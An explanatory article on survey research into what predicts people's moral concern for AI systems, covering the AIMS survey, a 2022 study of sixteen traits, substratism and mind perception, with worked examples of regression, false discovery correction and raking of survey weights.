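# Predictors of moral concern for artificial minds in survey research

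## What moral concern for AI means and why personal traits might shape it

Moral concern for artificial minds means treating an AI system's welfare as mattering for its own sake. Objecting to kicking a robot because the kick might hurt it shows moral concern for the robot, but objecting because the robot was expensive does not. In recent years, psychologists have surveyed samples of the public about this attitude, many of them in the United States, and looked for beliefs, dispositions and life circumstances that correlate with the answers. They call such a characteristic a predictor. Knowing whether or how strongly it applies to someone helps in guessing how much moral concern that person reports, but the characteristic need not have caused the concern.

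Much of the evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a repeated poll of American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report the first wave, which surveyed 1,232 people in November and December 2021. The Institute has a stake in the subject. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, says it works on the principle that getting people to care about more kinds of being is a key way to reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale. The AIMS researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data and code, which limits how far that stake could bias the results, though it could still influence which questions they ask.

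### What respondents actually answer

AIMS respondents read that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences ...". The survey's definition of "robots/AIs" was very broad and included physical robots, problem-solving software and digital copies of human brains, whether or not they exist yet. One respondent may therefore have been thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner while another was thinking of a digital copy of a human brain.

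The moral circle is the set of entities that a person thinks deserve moral concern, and that concern comes in degrees. In *Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2016) separate the breadth of concern (how many kinds of entity get any) from its depth (how much each gets), and their questionnaire captures both. People sort thirty entities, including family members, villains, chimpanzees and coral reefs, into an inner circle (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or the zone outside (0), for a total between 0 and 90. An early version also included objects such as rocks, but the researchers dropped the category because most participants struggled to think about a rock's moral standing. Some respondents may have the same trouble with a language algorithm.

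AIMS uses blunter questions. Respondents say how much they agree that "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle" and that "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong". They also rate how much moral concern they think they should show for each of eleven kinds of machine, including human-like companion robots, factory robots, AI personal assistants and exact digital copies of human brains. Other questions measure mind perception, which is how far a person attributes thoughts and feelings to an entity. Respondents rate from 0 to 100 how capable present-day robots and AIs are of "experiencing emotions", having feelings, thinking analytically and being rational. The researchers average related items into an index because an average of several answers is steadier than a single answer.

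These questions differ in a way that is easy to miss. The agreement items stipulate that the machine is sentient, while the ratings of the eleven kinds leave this open. A respondent who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything can agree that torturing a sentient one would be wrong and then give factory robots no concern whatever, without any contradiction. A trait that goes with one of these answers therefore need not go with the other. The wording adds some noise of its own: Pauketat and colleagues did not define "moral circle" or "welfare" for respondents, and they allow that some people may have misunderstood the terms. (They draw no particular distinction between "concern" and "consideration", and the two words are interchangeable here as well.)

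### Reading a correlation and a regression

Nearly all findings in this field are correlations or regression coefficients. An example with five invented respondents shows what these are. Each has rated how far they believe current AIs have feelings, reported how many hours a week they spend on science fiction, and rated their moral concern for AI from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Feelings attributed to AI (0–100) | Science fiction (hours a week) | Moral concern (1–5) |
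|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 80 | 4 | 5 |

Ignoring science fiction for now, we can calculate the correlation between feelings and concern. The average for feelings is 40 and the average for concern is 3. We multiply each person's distance from the first average by their distance from the second, then add the five products to get 160. Given how spread out the two columns are, the largest possible sum is 200, so the correlation (written r) is 160 divided by 200, or 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that all five people fall on a straight rising line, −1 would mean a straight falling line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

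A regression finds the line that best predicts one column from the other, which here is concern = 1.4 + 0.04 × feelings. The 0.04 is the regression coefficient. It means that a person who rates AI feelings 25 points higher has, on average, one more point of concern. The size of a coefficient depends on the units. If the feelings scale ran from 0 to 10, the coefficient would be 0.4 for the same people. A standardised coefficient avoids this problem by measuring both columns in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. One standard deviation is 31.6 points for feelings and 1.58 for concern, so the standardised coefficient is 0.04 × 31.6 ÷ 1.58 = 0.8, the same as the correlation. The two are always equal when there is only one predictor.

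Variance explained, or R squared, measures how much smaller the squared errors are when we predict from the line instead of guessing the average for everyone. Guessing the average, 3, gives squared errors that add up to 10, while predicting from the line gives 3.6. The line removes 64 percent of the error, and 0.64 is the square of the correlation, 0.8. Squaring shrinks small correlations a great deal. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of attitudes to pet robots, people who tended to see human qualities in things were more receptive to robots as companions, but the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in receptivity.

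When science fiction is added to the same regression, the standardised coefficient for feelings drops from 0.8 to about −0.05, science fiction gets 0.95, and R squared rises to 0.81. The coefficient for feelings drops, even though the data are the same, because the two predictors are strongly correlated (0.9) and a regression with several predictors measures only what each one adds while the others stay fixed. Five people could not support such a conclusion in a real study, but the same thing happens with samples of a thousand. A trait that predicts strongly alone can have a negligible coefficient once a correlated trait is included, so "not a significant predictor" often means only that another trait in the model already explains the same variation.

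The regression tables for the 2021 AIMS wave give unstandardised coefficients, with a note that larger ones indicate stronger effects. That interpretation is reliable only for predictors on the same scale. In AIMS, the score for one trait is an average of two answers and the score for another is a sum of four, so a one-point difference does not mean the same thing for both.

### Who should care, according to the theories

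The most developed theory starts from the feelings people see in others. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online questionnaires in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The comparisons covered eighteen mental capacities, which fell into two groups that the researchers named experience (such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure) and agency (such as self-control, memory, planning and thought). People said it would be more painful to harm characters with more perceived experience (r = 0.85), and agency mattered much less (r = 0.26). Agency was the stronger predictor of which characters people thought deserved punishment (r = 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience).

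Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) propose in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* that people see an entity as a moral patient, something that others can wrong, when they think it can suffer, and as a moral agent, something they can blame, when they think it can intend and act. Nobody can inspect another mind directly, so on this view moral judgments depend on how people perceive an entity's mind, which can differ enormously from one person to the next. The theory predicts that people who attribute feelings to AI systems will show more moral concern for them, and that attributing only intelligence will increase concern much less. AI is an interesting test because, as *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* recounts, people have tended to credit robots with moderate agency and little capacity for experience.

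The correlations of 0.85 and 0.26 do not directly support this prediction, because they are across thirteen characters, with many people's answers averaged for each. They show which entities receive moral concern, but a survey on AI measures which people give it, and a pattern across entities need not hold across people. Gray, Young and Waytz do cite some evidence that compares people, which is that those who score higher on psychopathy attribute less experience to adults, children and animals. But they also cite a result suggesting that causation could run the other way. People who ate beef jerky on experimenters' instructions later ascribed less mind to cows than people who ate cashews. If people deny minds to whatever they have already decided to use, low mind perception could result from low moral concern, and researchers cannot tell from a one-off survey which causes the other.

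AIMS makes the prediction even less clear because its mind perception index averages two items on emotion with two on reasoning. Someone who thinks AI is highly analytical but has no feelings gets a middling score, even though, under the theory, that person has no reason to care about it. AIMS also includes mind perception among its measures of moral consideration, as an outcome to predict, whereas the theory uses it as the explanation. Studies in this literature use it both ways.

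If seeing a mind in something increases moral concern for it, people who more readily see minds in nonhuman things should show more concern for AI. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), in *Who Sees Human?*, argue that anthropomorphism, here the general tendency to attribute human-like mental qualities to nonhuman things, is a stable difference between people and predicts how much moral care they extend to a nonhuman agent. Their questionnaire has fifteen items, which the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists in full. Five are about animals, five are about natural things (such as whether the ocean has consciousness or the wind has intentions) and five are about technology, including cars and television sets.

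The AIMS version is much narrower. It keeps the questions about whether the average robot has consciousness and whether the average computer has a mind of its own, adds one about the intentions of AI and one about the emotions of digital simulations, and leaves out the questions about cheetahs and the wind. The resulting measure is hard to distinguish from mind perception of AI, so a strong association between the two in AIMS data would show little more than that people answer similar questions similarly.

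Techno-animism, the belief that artificial things can have a spirit, is similar to anthropomorphism and is predicted to relate to moral concern in the same direction. The AIMS survey measures it with two items, one of which is "Artificial beings contain a spirit." Researchers measure the two traits separately because a person can believe that an artificial thing has a spirit without thinking that the spirit resembles a human mind.

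The theory of substratism assumes that prejudice may shape people's moral concern for AI. It borrows from research on speciesism, which Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, define as assigning different moral worth based on species membership. They consider speciesism a prejudice like racism or sexism, and much of their argument rests on cases where mental capacity doesn't explain how people treat animals. For example, pigs and dogs have similar mental and emotional abilities, yet many societies eat pigs and pamper dogs. They built a six-item scale from a pool of 27, avoiding items that depend on how intelligent animals are or how much they suffer, so that the score would reflect moral attitudes rather than factual beliefs. One original item is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective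 Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, adapted the scale to machines, and AIMS uses two items of this kind: "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" and "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to".

Substratism is prejudice against entities because they are made of non-biological material, so it should be associated with less moral concern. But neither of the two items measuring it mentions material. A respondent who agrees that artificial beings count for less might be prejudiced against silicon, or might believe that these beings feel nothing. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, raised the equivalent question about animals, asking whether people rank them lower because of perceived differences in mental capacity or merely because humans favour their own kind. For AI, the two explanations differ over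 a person who accepts that a machine suffers and still discounts it. Mind perception theory predicts concern from that person, while the substratism account does not. Agreeing that artificial beings always count for less is also nearly a statement of low moral concern, so some of the association between substratism and moral concern comes from the items' wording.

To explain prejudices of this sort, psychologists often look to social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. A typical survey item is "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody." People who score high on it tend to show more prejudice against ethnic minorities and other human groups, and Caviola and colleagues describe a model in which the same beliefs that justify ranking people also justify ranking humans over animals. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) extended the idea from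 animals to machines in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, a survey that tested sixteen traits at once. They expected people with a stronger orientation to show less moral concern for AI. But if the orientation works by making people substratist, its coefficient will be close to zero in a regression that holds substratism fixed, much as happened to the feelings column in the invented table. A small coefficient there would therefore not refute the theory.

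The idea of threat also comes from research on conflict between human groups. Pauketat and Anthis distinguish realistic threat, which concerns jobs, resources and physical safety, from identity threat, the sense that another group makes one's own seem less distinctive. They expected people who feel either kind of threat from AI to show less moral concern for it. Identity threat complicates the link between anthropomorphism and moral concern, since several studies they review suggest that robots may unsettle people by seeming human. Seeing AI as human-like could then raise concern in some people and lower it in others, and the two effects would partly cancel out in an average.

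The remaining account, and the simplest, is that some people care about more things than others do. People who already have moral concern for strangers, chickens and redwood trees should extend it to AI more readily. Crimston and colleagues treat this breadth of concern as a distinct trait, related to empathy and to perceiving experience in others but not reducible to them. If this account is right, concern for AI should correlate with concern for animals and the environment in surveys. This prediction could fail if concern for one kind of entity comes at the expense of another. Someone with a high total score for moral concern could still exclude AI altogether. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, in a 2021 paper whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *Bad People*, point out that a total score conceals such trade-offs. They hypothesised that some people value animals and ecosystems above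 marginalised groups of humans, while others do the opposite.

### Two meanings of "social integration"

In AIMS, social integration means the place of AI in human social life. It covers whether respondents see AI as a threat, whether they think it should be subservient to humans, and how closely connected to humans they think it is, which they show by choosing between pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. Respondents who see AI as more closely connected to humans are predicted to show more moral concern for it, just as people extend more moral concern to animals they see as more like themselves.

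In ordinary speech, "social integration" would more naturally describe how well connected respondents are to other people. In their 2007 theory of anthropomorphism, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo predict that people who lack a sense of social connection to other humans anthropomorphise more. If seeing a mind in something also brings moral concern for it, lonely people would be more concerned about AI than well-connected people. The AIMS items on social integration cannot test this because they measure how respondents see AI's ties to humans, not respondents' own ties.

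## A 2022 survey of sixteen psychological traits

Pauketat and Anthis's 2022 survey tests, on a single group of people, nearly every explanation above other than loneliness, which it also does not measure. AIMS uses shorter versions of several of the 2022 survey's trait measures, so that survey's strengths and faults carry over into much of the later evidence.

The researchers recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person earned $3.70 for about nineteen minutes of questions, plus a $2 bonus that they could give away at the end. Seventeen people failed an attention check, which left 283, with an average age of 34. Sixty percent were women, and the group leaned liberal, averaging 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The researchers did not weight the sample to match the American population, and Prolific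 users can differ from other samples, so the averages describe only these 283 people. Associations between traits and answers may generalise better, but a trait on which nearly everyone in the sample scores alike is unlikely to predict anything.

### Nine ways of asking about moral concern

The survey has nine outcomes. The "variance explained" column below shows how well all the predictors together account for each one.

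| Outcome | Scale | Average | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral exclusion of AI | 1 to 7 | 5.00 | 70% |
| Willingness to campaign for AI rights | 1 to 7 | 2.67 | 66% |
| Support for AI rights policies | 1 to 5 | 2.50 | 63% |
| Worth of future AIs' feelings compared with human feelings | 1 to 7 | 3.15 | 59% |
| Worth of current AIs' feelings compared with human feelings | 1 to 7 | 1.92 | 48% |
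| Mind perception, future AIs | 0 to 100 | 54.76 | 44% |
| Mind perception, current AIs | 0 to 100 | 36.38 | 28% |
| Donation | $0 to $2 | $0.29 | 19% |
| General moral expansiveness | 0 to 36 | 17.29 | 17% |

Moral exclusion is the average of three reversed items, including "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too." A high score means excluding AI from moral concern, so traits associated with more concern have negative coefficients. The mean score of 5 is above the midpoint, so the typical participant leaned towards exclusion.

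These percentages somewhat overstate how much the predictors explain. Each full regression has thirty predictors, including demographics, and thirty columns of random numbers would appear to explain about 11 percent of the variance on average in a sample this size. Adjusted R squared, which corrects for this, lowers the 70 percent to 66, the 44 percent to 37, and the 17 percent for general moral expansiveness to 7.

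That measure is a twelve-item version of the questionnaire by Crimston and colleagues. Only two of its items, "robot" and "AI", concern machines; the others include a neighbour, a refugee, a murderer and a chicken. It is therefore the survey's closest test of the idea that some people simply care about more things than others do. General expansiveness correlates only weakly with moral exclusion of AI (−0.26, or about 7 percent of shared variance), and the two machine items probably account for some of that correlation.

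The donation measure records what people did with real money, which is rare in this literature, but it mostly captures behaviour towards animals. Participants could keep their bonus or give some of it to one of five organisations: Mercy For Animals, the World Wildlife Fund, the Center for Reducing Suffering, the Future of Life Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The first two received the most donations, and the strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricts animal products. The measure's correlation with moral exclusion of AI is only −0.15.

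### Six steps of regression

Pauketat and Anthis used hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in batches and measures how much more variance each batch explains. The steps for moral exclusion of AI were as follows.

1. Demographics, including diet, religion, politics and how often a person deals with AI, explain 13 percent.
2. "Perspective" traits add nothing. These are future orientation (how much a person plans for the future) and abstract thinking, which the survey measures by asking, for example, whether "eating" is better described as "getting nutrition" or "chewing and swallowing".
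3. "Relational" traits add 11 points. These are social dominance orientation and identifying as a science fiction fan.
4. "Expansive" traits add 21 points. They are anthropomorphism, techno-animism, openness to experience, global citizenship (a sense of responsibility for the wider world) and human-centric norms, meaning how far the people who matter to a respondent do things like eat meat or deny that robots have feelings.
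5. "Technological" attitudes add 20 points. They are substratism, affinity for technology, perceived overlap between humans and AI, realistic threat and identity threat.
6. Positive and negative emotions towards AI add the last 5 points.

The order in which the batches go in affects how much each one adds, because the variance that two predictors share counts toward whichever goes in first. The five invented respondents from the previous section show this. If feelings attributed to AI go in first, they explain 64 percent of the variance in concern, and science fiction adds 17 points. If science fiction goes in first, it explains 81 percent, and feelings add next to nothing, so the total is the same.

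The coefficients also depend on the order in which the traits are entered. Pauketat and Anthis report each trait's coefficient from the step at which it first enters. In the invented data, feelings would therefore have a standardised coefficient of 0.8 if entered first and −0.05 if entered second.

The four strongest predictors of moral exclusion by coefficient size are substratism (0.48), techno-animism (−0.38), science fiction fan identity (−0.36) and positive emotions (−0.29). These coefficients don't form a ranking, because each comes from a regression with different controls. The regression for science fiction fan identity controls only for demographics, the two perspective traits and social dominance, and its coefficient might shrink a good deal if substratism were also controlled for. Positive emotions have the smallest coefficient of the four, but they enter last, in a regression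 that also controls for fourteen other traits and all the demographics.

Pauketat and Anthis registered their order in advance, on the assumption that basic traits and social outlooks come first, that broader beliefs and norms build on them, and that attitudes and emotions about technology build on those. The regression cannot test this causal assumption. The variance that science fiction shares with substratism should be attributed to science fiction if reading it makes people less prejudiced against machines, but not if people who are already open to machines are the ones who become fans.

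### Correcting for many tests

Testing sixteen traits against nine outcomes takes 144 tests, not counting demographics. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the one observed if the trait and the outcome were unrelated. So even if none of the sixteen traits were related to moral concern, about seven of the 144 tests would be significant by chance.

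The false discovery rate is the expected share of such false positives among a study's significant results. To limit it, Pauketat and Anthis used a procedure that the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. Suppose a study runs five tests and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, the first four are significant. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The smallest becomes 0.001 × 5/1 = 0.005, the second 0.012 × 5/2 = 0.03, the third 0.021 × 5/3 = 0.035 and the fourth 0.045 × 5/4 = 0.056. The fourth is now above 0.05, so it is no longer significant. (If a corrected value is larger than the one ranked after it, it takes that smaller value instead.) A cruder method would multiply every p-value by five, which would leave only the first result significant.

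The table gives the standardised coefficients for the three outcomes that Pauketat and Anthis report in full. Bold marks coefficients that are significant after correction, and a dagger marks those significant only before correction.

| Step | Trait | Moral exclusion of AI | Mind perception, future AIs | General moral expansiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Future orientation | .05 | −.01 | .02 |
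| 2 | Abstract thinking | .00 | −.01 | **.19** |
| 3 | Social dominance orientation | .02 | −.10 | −.02 |
| 3 | Science fiction fan identity | **−.36** | **.30** | .07 |
| 4 | Human-centric norms | **.15** | −.03 | −.09 |
| 4 | Anthropomorphism | −.07 | .08 | .07 |
| 4 | Global citizenship | −.16† | .16† | **.23** |
| 4 | Openness to experience | .04 | .01 | −.05 |
| 4 | Techno-animism | **−.38** | **.28** | .02 |
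| 5 | Affinity for technology | −.04 | −.02 | .11 |
| 5 | Substratism | **.48** | **−.30** | −.18† |
| 5 | Human-AI overlap | **−.15** | **.18** | .00 |
| 5 | Realistic threat | .06 | −.10 | .02 |
| 5 | Identity threat | .01 | .13† | .07 |
| 6 | Positive emotions | **−.29** | **.19** | .08 |
| 6 | Negative emotions | −.05 | −.01 | .09 |

After correction, global citizenship no longer significantly predicts either AI outcome. Identity threat is no longer significant for future mind perception, where, contrary to the theory, people who felt more threatened had attributed more mind to future AIs. Substratism is no longer significant for general moral expansiveness. Among the demographics, age no longer significantly predicts future mind perception (corrected p = 0.085), and political orientation narrowly misses significance for moral exclusion (corrected p = 0.055), where more conservative participants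 had excluded AI more.

The corrected p-values match a correction run separately within each regression, over fifteen to thirty tests at a time, which is more lenient than correcting across all nine outcomes together. This makes no difference to the four strongest predictors of moral exclusion, whose p-values are all below 0.001, but borderline results, such as the one for human-centric norms, deserve less trust.

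### Traits that predicted little

Surprisingly, anthropomorphism predicted only two of the nine outcomes: mind perception of current AIs and the worth of current AIs' feelings. One possible reason is that it was entered in the same regression step as techno-animism, which Pauketat and Anthis describe as a similar trait, so the two explain some of the same variance. The experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) still control for both traits as individual differences.

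Social dominance orientation also barely predicted moral exclusion. Its coefficient was only 0.02 even though it entered the regression two steps before substratism, so controlling for substratism cannot explain the weak result. Social dominance and substratism were also barely related in this sample (r = 0.16), although earlier research found a moderate link between social dominance and speciesism. The best remaining explanation is the sample. Participants averaged 2.26 out of 7 on social dominance, so the survey included few people who like hierarchy. The regression also already controlled for political orientation, and conservatives tend to score higher on social dominance.

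Openness to experience, future orientation, realistic threat and negative emotions did not predict any outcome in the table. The margin of error on a single coefficient is about ±0.12, so the survey can rule out a strong association between openness and moral exclusion but not a weak one. Some of the measures were also poor. Openness was measured with only two questions, and the three identity threat items had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means that the items move together perfectly) of 0.50, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Unreliable measures make associations look weaker than they are. Pauketat and Anthis also tested whether moderate threat works differently from high or low threat. They found curved relationships between identity threat and four outcomes, but none for realistic threat.

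### How the answers group together

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The 38 outcome questions fell into six groups, which the researchers condensed into three broader kinds of moral consideration: mind perception, psychological expansion (whom people place in their moral circle) and practical consideration (fairness, rights and policy).

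Questions about emotion and questions about reasoning fell into separate groups, which supports the worry about the AIMS mind perception index, since it averages the two kinds. The emotion questions also split into separate groups for current and future AIs, but the reasoning questions did not. Participants evidently thought that future machines might feel more than today's but reason in much the same way. In the moral circle questions, robots and AIs grouped with apple trees and apart from neighbours, refugees and chimpanzees.

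A cluster analysis, which groups people instead of questions, produced three clusters: 63 people with high moral consideration and positive emotions, 110 in the middle and 110 at the low end. The researchers describe the result as a gradient, and the clusters do not represent three types of person. One statistical criterion favoured two clusters and another favoured eight, and the researchers chose three partly by looking at the plot.

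In a comparison of generations that was not planned in advance, participants under 42 showed more concern for AI than older participants on several measures, including support for AI rights policies. However, the oldest group had only 22 people.

### When a predictor repeats the outcome

The survey's main finding is that substratism predicts moral exclusion, with a coefficient of 0.48. This can be criticized because the substratism items nearly restate the outcome. Someone who has just agreed that artificial beings always count for less than humans will find it awkward to agree a few minutes later that fairness applies to them, so a coefficient of this size is not very surprising.

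Other predictors share this problem with substratism. The positive emotions index includes compassion and respect for AI, which are close to forms of moral concern. The anthropomorphism questionnaire includes the question "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?", and anthropomorphism predicted only the two outcomes about the minds and feelings of current AIs. One would expect this pattern if anthropomorphism mattered only where its questions resemble the outcome.

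The survey itself allows a rough check. If shared wording explained everything, substratism should predict much less once the outcome is about something else. For future mind perception, which concerns what machines can do and not how much they count, its coefficient falls from 0.48 to 0.30 in size. That is smaller, but hardly negligible. (The still lower figure for general moral expansiveness is less informative, because that measure is mostly about humans, animals and plants.)

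Science fiction provides a better check on the effect of repeated wording. "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" shares no wording with any question about fairness to machines, yet fan identity still has a coefficient of −0.36. By the end of step 3, before the questions about spirits, consciousness and the moral rank of machines are added, the predictors explain 24 percent of the variance in moral exclusion, or 19 percent after adjustment. Perhaps a quarter of the differences between people, then, has nothing to do with repeated wording. This survey can't show how much of the remaining 46 points does. It is also unclear why fans care more, though they may simply have been picturing different machines from everyone else.

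Another way to reduce the problem is to measure the trait on a different day and word the outcome differently. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, did both. They gave 900 people a four-item scale that included "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans", and two days later asked them to judge a shop employee from a picture. Some participants learned that the employee was human, and others that it was a robot that looks and acts exactly like a human. The outcome measured how comfortable participants would be with the employee and how likely they would be to visit the shop and recommend it. The final sample was 610.

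Among the 65 percent with higher scores on the scale, ratings from 0 to 10 were 1.27 points lower for the robot than for the human. Ratings did not differ significantly among the rest. The scale therefore captures something that lasts at least two days and shows up in answers about shopping, which could not result from one question influencing answers to the next. The evidence is thin, though, because the p-value was 0.025 and the scale made no difference in a third group, whose members first rated the employee as a human and then learned that it was a robot. Comfort in a shop also differs from moral concern, since a person might avoid a robot cashier and still think it wrong to torture one.

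### Prejudice or disbelief

Even if the substratism scale measures something real, it may be measuring disbelief in machine feelings rather than prejudice. Later research suggests that this disbelief is widespread.

In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) reports a study by Ladak and Caviola in which 44 percent of participants believed that AI can never have feelings, 31 percent were unsure and 25 percent thought it possible. The researchers then tried to describe a machine that people would accept as sentient. Participants imagined a video call in 2200 with a warm, friendly colleague called Emma, who turns out to be an AI. Although they read that experts unanimously agree that Emma has genuine feelings, 70 percent attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma.

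Changing the description of Emma raised the ratings only marginally. The researchers tried describing a year of regular contact with her, making her an exact digital copy of a human brain, and giving her a robotic body with skin and hair, but none of these changes lifted her above the ant. Direct experience also had little effect in a study by Allen and Caviola, which Caviola also reports. Participants could earn more money by "harming" a version of GPT-4 that responded with vivid descriptions of pain and begged them to stop. Their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100. Most thought the pleading was pretence, which was reasonable because the researchers had instructed the model to plead.

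Belief that current systems are sentient is also uncommon in national samples. The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17 percent of Americans think some existing AI is sentient, almost the same as in 2021.

De Freitas and colleagues think that the disbelief is a kind of prejudice. In one of their experiments, everyone saw the same picture of a woman, but half read that it showed a robot indistinguishable from a human. On scales from 0 to 10 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, participants gave the human 7.01 and the robot 1.72. The less a participant saw the figure in the picture as a living organism, the fewer of these qualities they attributed to it. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny minds to robots because robots are not biological, and do so out of a wish to favour their own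 species.

The first half of that conclusion fits the data better than the second. The description covered how the robot looks, moves, talks and works, but did not specify that it feels anything, so participants who denied that it was conscious were not ignoring what they had read. They may sincerely believe that only living things can be conscious. That belief could be wrong, but it does not require ill will towards machines.

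Two other experiments in the same paper provide evidence about the motive. In one, people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and then wrote down why the argument was probably true. Those who saw the argument for robot minds were more comfortable with robots in shops (5.11 versus 3.88 out of 10) and more interested in having one as a companion. Beliefs about robot minds therefore affect at least people's comfort with robots. But when participants chose where to send a $1 donation, 50 percent of those who saw the argument for robot minds picked the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, compared with 40 percent of the others. With about a hundred people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

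The other experiment favours the prejudice account. When the researchers described robots as working in hazardous conditions, people became less willing to believe that the robots could understand being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. Dangerous work is not evidence about whether a robot has a mind. People seem to have changed their beliefs to justify how they planned to use the robots, much as in the experiment where eating beef jerky led people to see cows as having less of a mind.

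Both processes are probably at work, and the substratism scale adds them together. Separating them would mean asking the same respondents whether a machine can suffer and, if it can, how much its suffering counts. According to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026), the Sentience Institute was studying both substratism and beliefs about AI sentience in 2025. The Emma study suggests that the second question will be hard to ask, because people who read that a machine has feelings do not necessarily believe it. The same difficulty affects every survey item that begins with "sentient robots/AIs". Some people who disagree with such an item may be rejecting its premise, in which case their answers would reveal little about how they would treat a machine they believed could suffer.

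## How survey samples are weighted to match a population

Unlike the 2022 survey, AIMS is meant to describe American adults in general. The researchers use quotas to control who gets into the sample, then weight the responses so that some respondents count more than others.

The 2021 and 2023 samples in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) came from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys for money or other rewards. One panel, iSay, belongs to the market research company Ipsos, and others came from companies such as Dynata and Disqo.

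A quota is a target number of respondents of a given kind. If 51 percent of adults are women, the quota for women in a survey of 1,100 people is 561, and the panel company stops admitting women once it has that many. AIMS had quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. The researchers aimed for 1,100 people per wave and recruited more when a group was still below its quota.

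Quotas bring a sample close to the population but leave small gaps. Women made up 54 percent of the 2021 sample against a benchmark of 52 percent, and people with postgraduate degrees made up 16 percent against 13. To close these gaps, the researchers weighted each sample to estimates from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. A respondent with a weight of 2 counts as two people, and one with a weight of 0.5 counts as half a person. The researchers calculated the weights by raking, which is simple enough to do by hand.

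### Raking 100 respondents

Suppose 100 people answer a survey: 35 women with a degree, 20 women without one, 20 men with a degree and 25 men without. In the population, 50 percent of adults are women and 35 percent have degrees. The sample has too many of both, at 55 percent each. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.

We adjust gender first. The 55 women should count as 50 people, so we multiply each woman's weight by 50/55, or 0.909. The 45 men should also count as 50, so we multiply each man's weight by 50/45, or 1.111. This makes the weighted share with degrees 54.04 percent. To bring it down to 35 percent, we multiply the weight of everyone with a degree by 0.648 and everyone else's by 1.414.

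After the first round, education matches the population, but gender no longer does. Women have dropped to 46.3 percent of the weighted sample because a larger share of women than men had degrees, and the education adjustment reduced the weights of people with degrees. We start the second round from the new weights, multiplying the women's by 1.079 and the men's by 0.931. We then multiply the weights of people with degrees by 0.982 and those of people without by 1.010.

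| Step | Women, degree | Women, no degree | Men, degree | Men, no degree | Women in total | Degrees in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 55% | 55% |
| Round 1, gender | 31.82 | 18.18 | 22.22 | 27.78 | 50% | 54.04% |
| Round 1, education | 20.61 | 25.71 | 14.39 | 39.29 | 46.32% | 35% |
| Round 2, gender | 22.24 | 27.76 | 13.41 | 36.59 | 50% | 35.65% |
| Round 2, education | 21.84 | 28.04 | 13.16 | 36.96 | 49.87% | 35% |

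After two rounds, the share of women is off by 0.13 points, and software would repeat the process until the error was negligible. Dividing each number in the last row by the number of people in that group gives the individual weights: 0.62 for a woman with a degree, 1.40 for a woman without, 0.66 for a man with a degree and 1.48 for a man without.

Weighting can change a survey's results. Suppose 60 percent of respondents with degrees and 40 percent of those without agree that sentient AIs should have legal rights. Weighting would lower overall agreement from 51 percent, a narrow majority, to 47 percent.

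Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, describes raking as the most common way to weight opinion surveys. Raking is appealing partly because it needs only the population share for each category of a trait, not for every combination of categories across traits. For the six AIMS traits, the categories that Anthis and colleagues list form 4,320 possible combinations, about three and a half times the number of respondents in 2021, but raking needs only 26 shares.

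The drawback is that the combinations can still be wrong, as Kolenikov (2016) points out in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*. In the example, both totals match their targets, but women with degrees make up 21.8 percent of the weighted sample. The correct figure would be 17.5 percent if men and women in the population were equally likely to have a degree. Pollsters can also set targets for important combinations. Pew Research Center's *2023 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2023), for instance, lists gender by age and gender by education among its targets.

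### What unequal weights cost

Weighted results depend more heavily on some people than on others, so they vary more from sample to sample. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a measure of the loss, the design effect, which Ferreira (2026), in *weightflow*, gives as

design effect = n × (sum of the squared weights) ÷ (sum of the weights)²

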